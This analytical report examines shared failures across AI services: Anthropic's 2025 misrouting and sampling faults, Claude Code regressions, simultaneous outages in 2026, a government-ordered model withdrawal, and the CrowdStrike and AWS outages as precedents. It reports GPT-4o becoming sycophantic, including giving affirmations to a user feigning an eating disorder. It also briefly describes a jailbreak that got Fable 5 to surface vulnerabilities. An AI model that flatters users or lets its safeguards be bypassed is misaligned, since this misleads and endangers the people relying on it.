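Anthropic was preparing servers on which its Sonnet 4 model could read up to a million tokens at once (a token is a word or part of a word). On 5 August, some shorter requests began going to these servers by mistake and getting worse answers. At first this happened to about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests among servers, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16 percent during one hour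 on 31 August.

Output corruption began on 25 August, when Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on servers that use Google's chips. The model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and a programmer might get code with obvious syntax errors.

The remaining fault involved a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and sampling code then picks one at random from the most likely. In December 2024, engineers found that the code for Google's chips sometimes dropped the most likely token. Some steps used 16-bit numbers while the compiler had converted others to more precise 32-bit numbers, so two steps could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround,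 then removed it in late August 2025 when they installed new code that fixed the mismatch.

The workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault. To save time, the code used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and on Google's chips this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. If "penicillin" were by far the most likely next word in a list of a patient's allergies, the fault could exclude it, and the model would write something else. The error depended on how many requests a server was processing together and on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

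| Fault | Models affected | Platforms affected | Start | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Sonnet 4 | All three | 5 August | From 4 September; complete on Bedrock by 18 September |
| Output corruption | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own | 25 August | 28 August (Opus models), 2 September (Sonnet 4) |
| Compiler error | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own | 25 or 26 August | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |

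Repairing one model did not always protect the customers of another. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, by the programmer Willison, quotes a notice in which Anthropic said it had undone a faulty update to Opus 4.1 after 56.5 hours. The dates match those of the output corruption, which affected Sonnet 4 for about five more days.

### One model on three platforms

All three platforms offered Sonnet 4, so their misrouting rates can test whether a shared model fails everywhere at once. Misrouting affected 16 percent of requests on Anthropic's own service in the worst hour, peaked at 0.18 percent on Bedrock, and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Vertex AI.

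The 16 percent figure is for a single hour, whereas the Vertex AI figure covers about three weeks, or roughly 500 hours. But even if all the misrouted requests on Vertex AI had arrived in the same hour, they would have made up only about 0.2 percent of that hour's requests, assuming steady traffic.

The failures were so unequal because the fault was in the serving stack, not the weights. A hospital using Sonnet 4 through Bedrock and a bank using it through Anthropic would have been affected very differently, even though both depended on the same model. In the earlier probability model, the common-cause fraction c is higher for two customers on the same platform than for two on different platforms. The platforms were still not fully independent, since misrouting affected all three, and Bedrock's customers were the last to get the complete repair.

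Misrouting also affected customers of Anthropic's own service unevenly. About 30 percent of those who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. A small share of requests can affect a large share of users because each user sends many. If each request is routed independently and has a 0.8 percent chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30 percent chance of having at least one misrouted.

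The routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests probably went there too. Sticky routing concentrates the damage on fewer users, each of whom gets a run of bad answers.

### Why silent degradation is hard to detect

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open the investigation that found the faults until late that month. On 9 September, five weeks after the misrouting began, the company gave customers its dates in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices.

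Before releasing a change widely, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, has engineers try the change, and releases it to a small group. The benchmarks missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not reported. Symptoms differed between platforms, so the complaints looked random. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them with the routine change they had made that day.

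Rare faults are also hard to detect because they barely change a model's test score. Suppose a model normally answers 80 percent of test questions correctly, and a fault affects 0.8 percent of requests and makes every affected answer wrong. The expected score falls to 79.4 percent. On 1,000 newly drawn questions, chance alone typically moves a fault-free model's score by about 1.3 points, so testers could not distinguish the fall from chance. They would need nearly 16,000 questions to make the fall twice as large as the typical chance variation. A fault that affected 16 percent of requests would lower the score by almost 13 points, which would be obvious, but only if the test questions went through the live servers during the hours when the fault was at its worst. After the incident, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

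Automatic monitors detect crashes better than bad answers. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, not monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7 percent in other cloud services. Of the severe AI incidents studied in depth, 14.5 percent involved invalid output returned without an error. Engineers also took about 70 percent longer on average to deal with AI incidents. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so monitoring may have improved since.

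Complaints are an unreliable guide too, because users also complain when nothing has changed. In autumn 2025, OpenAI investigated reports that its programming assistant Codex had become worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), written with the Codex team, reported several small faults but no single large one that would explain a steady decline. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug in the sampling code made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. Users of Claude had seen almost the same symptom, though it had a different cause.

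Customers have little means of checking for themselves whether a model has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, and recorded the probabilities the models gave to the next token. Over more than four months they detected 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with downloadable weights. When they asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

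Another method needs only the model's answers, so it also works on endpoints that do not reveal these probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts on which two next tokens are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change in the model can change its answer. In 23 days of monitoring, 8 of 53 endpoints changed persistently. One provider's public log confirmed that the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

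Both methods detect changes in a model, but they don't show whether its answers have become worse. They would also probably miss a fault like the early misrouting. As the researchers ran it, the method based on near-ties sent up to 15 queries a day to each endpoint. If each query had a 0.8 percent chance of reaching a faulty server, none of the 15 would reach one on 89 percent of days.

### Changes to products built on a sound model

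Anthropic published another postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, in April 2026 after weeks of complaints about Claude Code. The company attributed the complaints to three changes in its products between 4 March and 20 April. The model's weights had not changed, and the faults did not affect customers who sent requests directly to the model through Anthropic's programming interface (API).

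On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how much the model reasoned by default before answering, because long pauses made the program seem frozen. The company announced the change within the product. Its tests had suggested only a slight loss of quality, but users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

A bug followed on 26 March. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to save time and money, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later step. The model therefore continued working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, much as the old workaround had hidden the compiler fault. Engineers took more than a week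 to confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

Finally, on 16 April, Anthropic added a standing instruction that limited the model to 25 words between tool uses and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. In a later, broader set of tests, two models scored 3 percent lower on one test, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

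These changes also affected Cowork, another Anthropic product, and the Agent SDK, a kit for building AI agents. According to Anthropic, as quoted in Mint's *Did Anthropic 'dumb down' Claude Code?*, Cowork was affected because it runs on the kit. Outside developers can use the same kit, so a fault in one company's product layer could in principle spread to products used in several sectors. Anthropic gave no figures for outside products.

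Tampering with a model's standing instructions can also affect its users. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions affected users of xAI's Grok model on the social network X. The company blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

### An update that changed the weights

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o with further training that changed the model itself and made it sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

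In this kind of training, the model writes answers, several scoring systems rate them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The update added a score based on whether ChatGPT users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new score and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

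The update did well in OpenAI's pre-launch tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought that the model felt slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead because the trial had gone well. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour contradicted the company's own published guidelines for its models. Those guidelines included a standard against sycophancy, but nobody tested the update against it.

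The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A hacker told followers that the standing instructions before and after the rollback differed in ways that might explain the flattery. Because OpenAI had edited them on Sunday night, the differences do not establish that the original instructions caused it.

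OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. At most that many people received the update through ChatGPT, since some may not have used GPT-4o on those days. The fault could affect any question on which the user already had an opinion, so it was more general than a factual error about one drug. The model could have agreed too readily with a doctor who suggested a wrong diagnosis and with a bank analyst who wrongly cleared a payment.

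### Reach, detection and repair

The table compares the incidents by the layer in which each fault lay.

| | Claude, August–September 2025 | Claude Code, March–April 2026 | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | Serving stack | Product layer | Weights |
| Reach | Up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's service, far fewer elsewhere | Claude Code, Cowork and the Agent SDK, but not the API | Potentially everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
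| Detection | About three weeks before the investigation began | Complaints from early March, but over a week to find the cause of the memory bug | About three days |
| Start to first repair | 3 to 30 days, depending on the fault | 4 to 34 days, depending on the change | About three days, with full reversal after about five |

The change in the weights potentially reached the most people, but OpenAI also detected it soonest. Sycophancy was easy to recognise in casual conversation, and the update was an obvious likely cause. Misrouting affected few requests at first and lasted a month. If faults that affect more people are generally found sooner, a defect that severely affects every customer would probably not last long, though it could still harm several sectors during the same weekend. Three incidents are too few to establish this pattern, and a defect that only specialists could recognise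 might spread just as widely and last much longer.

The deepest layer, the model's weights, was not the hardest to repair. OpenAI could restore the old weights in about a day because it had kept them and controlled the servers. Anthropic had to separate several overlapping faults before it knew what to undo, and then took two weeks to extend the misrouting repair to every platform. Customers didn't have to install anything for either of these repairs. However, Anthropic fixed the memory bug in Claude Code in a new version of the program, so the fix helped only people running that version.

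### Missing evidence of harm in critical sectors

None of these accounts identifies the sectors whose users got bad answers or establishes whether anyone was harmed. If the model had left out a patient's allergy in August 2025, the error would have been in a hospital's files, not in Anthropic's benchmarks. The accounts therefore meet the first condition for direct evidence, an identified common cause, but not the other two, which are effects in at least two critical sectors and recorded consequences.

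There is evidence that GPT-4o gave dangerous answers, but not that anyone was injured as a result. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a Bloomberg report in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT provided them.

A later fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, has a clearer connection to a critical sector, healthcare. Copilot's chat summarised confidential emails from users' sent and draft folders despite settings that should have prevented it. Microsoft identified the bug on 21 January 2026 and began releasing a fix in February, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026). A notice about the bug appeared on a support site for National Health Service staff in England, and BBC News' *Microsoft error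 sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot* reported that the notice implied the health service had been affected.

So one software fault seems to have reached a health service and other organisations during the same weeks. It breached confidentiality but did not make the model's answers wrong, and the BBC's report of the notice does not establish that it affected any patient's care. The fault, which Microsoft attributed to a "code issue", was in the product, so it is not evidence of a defect in the underlying model.

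Ontario's auditor general found errors closer to the hospital example in AI scribes, which turn conversations between doctors and patients into medical notes. Most of the approved products produced inaccurate, incomplete or invented notes, according to OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026). Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that the tests used two simulated consultations, so they show a risk to patients, not actual harm. The OECD entry also reports errors in some actual use, but an AI system wrote that assessment.

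Several vendors' scribes made mistakes, but no one has traced them to a shared model. The mistakes could come from a common component or from conversations that are hard for any scribe to summarise. To tell these causes apart, investigators would need to know which model each product used and whether products built on the same model made the same mistakes.

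## Outages and withdrawals that removed AI models from many users

When an AI model becomes unavailable, outsiders can learn which organisations depend on it and what they do without it, although losing service is a different failure from getting a wrong answer. Two events in 2026 are especially informative. Three competing AI services failed on the morning of 3 September, and in June Anthropic withdrew two models from every customer within hours of a government order.

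### Three services fail on one morning

On Thursday 3 September 2026, Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, which is developed by SpaceX's subsidiary xAI, each stopped working for some users. The times below are in Pacific Time and come from company statements and status notices that WIRED, Xinhua (*Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages*, 2026) and other outlets collected.

| Service | Start | End | Company's explanation |
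|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | An unspecified infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 | 10:05 | An outage at SpaceX's Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 | 9:55 | A routing error |

The fault at Anthropic affected its website, its programming tools and the API that other companies' products use to access its models. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's notices, lists the new Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 among the affected models, along with older ones such as Opus 4.6. Because models of different generations failed together, the fault was probably in the serving stack or a data centre, not in any model's weights.

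Ticong (2026) calculated in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that all three services had problems at once for 93 minutes, from the start of OpenAI's routing error at 7:43 to the end of Claude's errors at 9:16. But OpenAI told WIRED that it had put a solution in place by about 8:17, which would cut the worst of the overlap to 34 minutes. OpenAI's status notices, which Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) reproduces, run from 7:58 to 9:55, and Xinhua mentions a second period of errors. "Elevated errors" also means that some requests failed while others succeeded, so the three services may never have been completely unavailable at the same time.

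Some reports counted Google's Gemini as a fourth failure. Users complained about it, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no acknowledgement from Google and no matching event in Google Cloud's service history. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an AI-written summary, still lists Gemini among the outages "confirmed by the companies". Anyone using such a database to count the providers that failed together would count one too many.

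### Why a common cause is hard to establish from outside

The evidence for a common cause is strongest for Claude and Grok. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that in May Anthropic agreed to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre. The two services began to fail within seven minutes of each other. SpaceX apologised to its "impacted compute partners" but did not name them, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Claude users received "overloaded" errors, according to IsDown, as they would if Anthropic had suddenly lost part of its computing capacity.

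This evidence does not establish that the outages shared a cause, because many other faults can also overload a service. Claude recovered about 50 minutes before Grok, which could mean either that Anthropic moved its work to other sites or that the failures were unrelated. If Anthropic leases all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably runs on other machines, and a single fault would have had to affect both. Reporters asked Anthropic whether Memphis was involved, but it did not say.

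Nothing comparable links ChatGPT to the other two. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no failure of their cloud platforms that day, and Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, told ITPro that its services were working normally. A smaller supplier could still have failed without any public status page showing it.

Some users on X suggested another link, that people who had lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing is consistent with this, since ChatGPT's trouble began 80 minutes after Claude's. A partial precedent is the morning in June 2024 when ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity all went down. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reports that Perplexity blamed a surge in requests. If the same thing happened in September 2026, ChatGPT's failure was part of a cascade, and customers' switch to backup services helped cause it. OpenAI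 attributed the failure to a routing error and did not mention extra traffic, but heavy load can expose a routing fault, so its explanation doesn't rule this out. Testing the idea would require OpenAI's request counts for the hour before 7:43.

A rough calculation shows that the coincidence in timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) cites Anthropic's own figure that the Claude API was available about 99.05 percent of the time in the 90 days to late April. Suppose three services are each out 1 percent of the time, in separate two-hour outages at random moments. Each would have about 44 outages a year, and all three would be out at once 3 × 44 × 0.01² times a year, or about once in 76 years.

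However, outages probably do not happen at random times, because engineers make changes and users send most requests during working hours. If every outage happened in the busiest quarter of the week, all three services would be down together 16 times as often, or about once in five years, without any shared fault. If Claude and Grok did fail from one cause, the chance that ChatGPT would fail independently within the same three hours is about 1 in 40 if outages are random, and about 1 in 10 if they happen in the busy hours.

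Two other incidents show how much customers depend on the provider's own account to learn what caused an outage. On 23 July 2026, ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API gave errors for much of the day. According to OpenAI (2026), a supplier's network maintenance went wrong in one region, and the supplier's automatic defences against floods of hostile traffic then caused a second wave of disruption. On another occasion, the same three products failed in two waves because of an OpenAI configuration update that the company says was incompatible with an internal service. The two incidents would have looked much alike to a customer, but only the supplier's fault could have spread to other AI companies.

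The cause made little difference on the day to a customer whose fallback was another AI company's model. As CircleID observes, separate failures within the same few hours can cause much the same trouble as a shared one. The cause matters more for estimating how often such outages will happen again. If Claude and Grok depend on one site, an organisation that pays for both has less protection than it thinks, and it cannot find this out from their status pages.

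### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The cause of the other event, an export-control order, is public. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic supplied it to far fewer customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received the order, which covered both models, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night.

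The order required Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. It did not demand a general shutdown (CADE Project, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, 2026). Sorting customers by nationality was impractical because Anthropic serves them from a shared cloud service (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, 2026), so the only quick way to comply was to cut off Americans too.

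Changing platforms would not have restored access. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions". In the 2025 misrouting, by contrast, a customer's choice of platform had made a very large difference.

The reason for the order was a reported jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's safeguards. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no specific details and that the company had received only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. A model has to find a flaw to fix it, and an attacker could use what it finds. Anthropic said that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find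 them without a jailbreak.

Accounts differ on what led the government to act. *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had warned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials. Amazon's researchers had reportedly used Fable 5 to obtain information that could help in cyberattacks. On 9 June, the UK AI Security Institute's red-team lead had announced that the team had developed a jailbreak within a few hours. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, wrote that the White House had asked Anthropic to patch or withdraw Fable 5 and that the company had declined. Anthropic challenged his account.

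Anthropic's main objection also applies to other providers. It argued that every safeguard in the industry can be defeated in some narrow way, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new models from being released. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument. But if models from different developers do share vulnerabilities, as the laboratory evidence suggests, a regulator who withdraws one model over a shared vulnerability may have grounds to withdraw its rivals too. The government did not withdraw rival models in June. It did ask OpenAI to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6, but a delay does not remove a model from people already using it.

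Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, so customers could go back to a slightly older model without a new contract. This would have helped much less on 3 September, when Opus 4.8 was among the models giving errors. An older model is a useful fallback when a newer one is withdrawn, but not when there is a fault in the computers that run both.

### Who lost access in June

The clearest report concerns the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), citing two anonymous sources, reports that some analysts learned on the Friday that they would lose Mythos 5. The change could disrupt some of the agency's work, but one source thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. The agency may also have had few ways to use Mythos 5 even before the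 change. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* later reported talks on restoring the spy agencies' access.

Evidence about other users is more limited. SoftwareSeni's *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access* reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access 11 days after gaining it. Its access would then have begun around 1 June, before Anthropic launched Mythos 5, so either the date is wrong or the agency had been using an earlier version.

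It is also unclear whether any banks lost access. GARP, a professional association for risk managers, names JPMorgan Chase among the partners that received Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, to search for flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received it. But IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that some American partners kept their access to the preview, so a bank's place on the list does not show that it lost a tool it was using.

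Losing Mythos may have mattered little to operators of industrial equipment. BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026) reports that security experts had already been telling them they did not need it. The operators would in any case have lost help with finding software flaws, which can usually wait a few weeks, rather than a system that controls pumps or payments.

The government eased the order in stages. By 27 June it had allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions, according to a source in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Both models became available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

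Fable 5 was withdrawn after only three days of public availability, so few organisations could have come to depend on it, except those whose software automatically adopts a provider's latest model. National Law Review warned such firms of possible interruptions and advised them to check which model their systems were calling. The withdrawal is good evidence of how quickly an order can remove a model everywhere, but it is little guide to the harm of removing one that had been in daily use for a year.

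### Counting outages from user complaints

It is hard to determine whether such failures are becoming more common. The figure that news reports cite most often comes from Ookla, which runs Downdetector, a site where people report that a service is not working. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports that the company counted 6 major disruption days in the United States at four AI services in the first quarter of 2025, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Microsoft Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2.

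IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* explains that a day counts as a major disruption if a service receives more than ten times its median number of daily reports. This definition makes a fast-growing service look unreliable. If a service was small for most of the period, its median might be 20 reports a day. Once its users increase tenfold, an ordinary day brings 200 reports, and slight trouble pushes the total over the threshold. Something like this may have happened with Claude, whereas ChatGPT already had a large audience and would have needed a much bigger failure to reach the threshold. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* links the rise in disruptions across AI services to growing business use and heavier workloads.

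Growth in Claude's audience cannot explain the whole increase, because disruption days at the other three services at least doubled. Those three had 12 between them in early 2026, while all four services together had six a year earlier. But the other three services' audiences may have grown too.

Complaints also reveal little about how long a service was down. NoCode.tech's *User-Reported AI Disruptions Surged 8.5× in a Year* stresses that Ookla's figures do not measure uptime. Anthropic's availability figure of 99.05 percent amounts to about 20 hours of disruption in 90 days. Spread over Claude's 39 "major disruption days", that would be roughly half an hour a day, so many of those days may have had only short interruptions. The comparison is rough because the two periods do not quite match and Anthropic's figure covers only the API.

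OECD's *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* (2026) describes an outage on 19 July as worldwide, based on just over 250 complaints, mostly from people using Apple's mobile software. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 250 complaints cannot show how many lost service.

Ookla's total also doesn't show whether services failed at the same time. It adds up each service's disruption days separately, so two services that fail on the same day count as two, just as they would if they had failed a month apart. The total could have risen from 6 to 51 without any services failing together.

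### Reported effects on critical services

Few effects of AI outages on hospitals, banks, utilities and public services have been documented. Xinhua, WIRED, ITPro, Engadget, Ticong and CircleID reported failures of chatbots, programming tools and office software on 3 September, but their accounts name no critical service that had to delay treatment, stop payments or cut supply. The OECD entry treats the loss of access itself as the harm.

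Two universities published notices that day. Duke IT's *AI* (2026) lists two affected services at Duke University in North Carolina, ChatGPT Edu and DukeGPT. Someone who knew only the name DukeGPT might not have realised that it relied on an outside company. Eighteen minutes after confirming OpenAI's outage, Duke's staff added that Claude was also having trouble, so switching between the two was no immediate help. The University of Iowa's notice covered the same failures, but the university had seen no direct effect on its users. It advised them to try again shortly and to use other tools for anything critical.

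That advice suggests one reason for the lack of reported harm. An outage of about three hours inconveniences someone drafting a document, and in most places staff can still do the work by hand. The June withdrawal lasted much longer, but almost nobody had had time to build the withdrawn models into their work. Neither event shows what would happen if an established model disappeared for weeks.

Harm may also have gone unreported. Hospitals and banks have little reason to publicise an outage of a few hours, and those that buy AI from a vendor may record only that the vendor's product failed.

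## Earlier failures that hit many sectors at once

On 19 July 2024, ordinary security software failed, with a known cause and recorded harm in two or more critical sectors. None of the AI faults and outages described so far has both. The software was Falcon, made by the American company CrowdStrike, which customers use to watch their computers for signs of attack.

### How CrowdStrike's update passed its tests

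Falcon runs a program called a sensor on each computer. CrowdStrike changes the sensor only occasionally, but several times a day it sends out small files that describe new patterns of attack. Falcon also contains AI models, but the fault did not involve them.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a sensor released in February 2024 that could handle a new type of pattern. This type's definition had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for five months because every pattern had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value.

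The automated tests missed the mismatch because all 12 test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field. The program that checked new files before release missed it too, because it relied on the faulty definition, which specified 21 values from the sensor. The new type passed a stress test, and the first few files that used it worked on customers' computers. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a pattern that required a specific value in the last field. The sensor looked for a 21st value, read memory beyond the end of its list, and crashed Windows.

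CrowdStrike's several checks all missed the same error because they shared an assumption. The company also sent the faulty file to all its customers at once instead of starting with a small group. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), the file went out at 04:09 UTC and a corrected version replaced it at 05:27. Windows computers with a recent sensor were at risk if they downloaded the file during those 78 minutes. Computers running Linux or macOS kept working because they do not use the file.

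In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The effects were broad because many of those machines belonged to organisations that run critical services. According to testimony in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), CrowdStrike's customers included 538 of the 1,000 largest American companies and 43 of the 50 states. A supplier's share of all computers, or of all AI users, can therefore badly understate how much damage its failure would do.

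### Why each computer needed its own repair

The corrected file could not by itself fix a computer that had already crashed. Falcon's driver loads while Windows is still starting, so that it can catch malicious software that also starts early. An affected computer could therefore crash again before it downloaded the correction. Some users succeeded by restarting repeatedly, according to *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update* (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, Congressional Research Service, 2024). Otherwise, according to GeekWire, someone had to start the computer in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the faulty file.

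CrowdStrike corrected the file in 78 minutes, but restoring the computers took about ten days. The company introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and by 29 July about 99 percent of Windows sensors were online again.

### Airlines, hospitals and banks

The same defect harmed some airlines much more than others. Five US airlines grounded flights, and most had recovered after the weekend. Delta took longer, cancelling about 7,000 flights over several days, and expected to lose $380 million in revenue (Fortune, 2024).

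The best figures for hospitals come from *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers repeatedly checked over the internet whether hospitals' systems responded. They detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, all of which used records software from one company, Epic. Of 1,098 disrupted services, 239 directly concerned patient care, including access to scans and fetal monitoring. Most hospitals whose downtime could be measured recovered within six hours, but about 8 percent took more than two days.

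One of the two methods checked the connections that other software uses to retrieve patient records. It found 128 failures on 19 July, compared with an average of 6 a day in the previous two weeks, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The researchers could not see whether staff had worked around the problem or whether any patients were harmed. At the House hearing, however, members of Congress described cancelled surgeries and disruption to emergency call systems.

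During the CrowdStrike outage, banks had trouble processing transactions, some customers could not reach their accounts, and some employees could not log on. Cho and colleagues list Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo among those affected. In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) saw "minimal consumer harm" among the firms it regulates. The FCA also reported in *CrowdStrike outage* that some affected firms provided services to other regulated firms, which increased the disruption. The common-mode failure therefore led to a cascade from these firms to the firms they served.

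The US Government Accountability Office also names transport, health care and finance as disrupted sectors in *CrowdStrike Chaos Highlights Key Cyber Vulnerabilities with Software Updates*. Each sector ran its own copy of the software, so the failure did not spread from the banks to the hospitals. This makes the incident the clearest case of one software component failing across critical sectors, which is the kind of event Geer and colleagues warned about in 2003.

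A fault in an AI model could spread the same way, because a provider's change to the model can also reach every customer at once and expose a defect that has been there for months. The severity is less comparable, because Falcon's crash disabled everything on the computer, whereas a hospital that loses a hosted AI model can still open its patient records. The figure of 759 hospitals therefore can't be used to forecast the effects of an AI outage unless hospitals come to depend on a model as completely as they depend on Windows.

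### When the shared part is a hosting region

CrowdStrike's customers each had a copy of the faulty file. The October 2025 failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing, instead affected customers who depended on the same running system. It began in AWS's Northern Virginia region, a group of data centres.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* attributes the disruption to a conflict between copies of a program, which ran in parallel so that one could fail without stopping the work. The program updates the directory where other software looks up the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. Late on 19 October, one of the three copies was running unusually slowly and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy had just finished its own update and was deleting old lists, including the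 one now in use. This left DynamoDB's directory entry empty, and the program could not repair it.

Engineers restored the directory in less than three hours, but the effects lasted more than 14. Without DynamoDB, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had gradually lost contact with them. When DynamoDB returned, this system tried to reconnect to so many servers that it could not finish reconnecting to any of them in time. The engineers had no established procedure for this, so they had to experiment carefully. Later, automatic health checks marked some working equipment as faulty and took it out of service.

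This was a common-mode failure for AWS's customers and a cascade inside AWS. Virtual servers that were already running kept working, but customers could not start new ones. Customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could use those copies, although the data lagged behind. But some users of Redshift, another AWS database product, lost access in every region because Redshift relied on a system in Northern Virginia to check their credentials.

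AWS explains the cause of the failure but names no affected customers or sectors, so its account doesn't establish the harm. One effect the public would have noticed was that callers to companies using AWS's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence.

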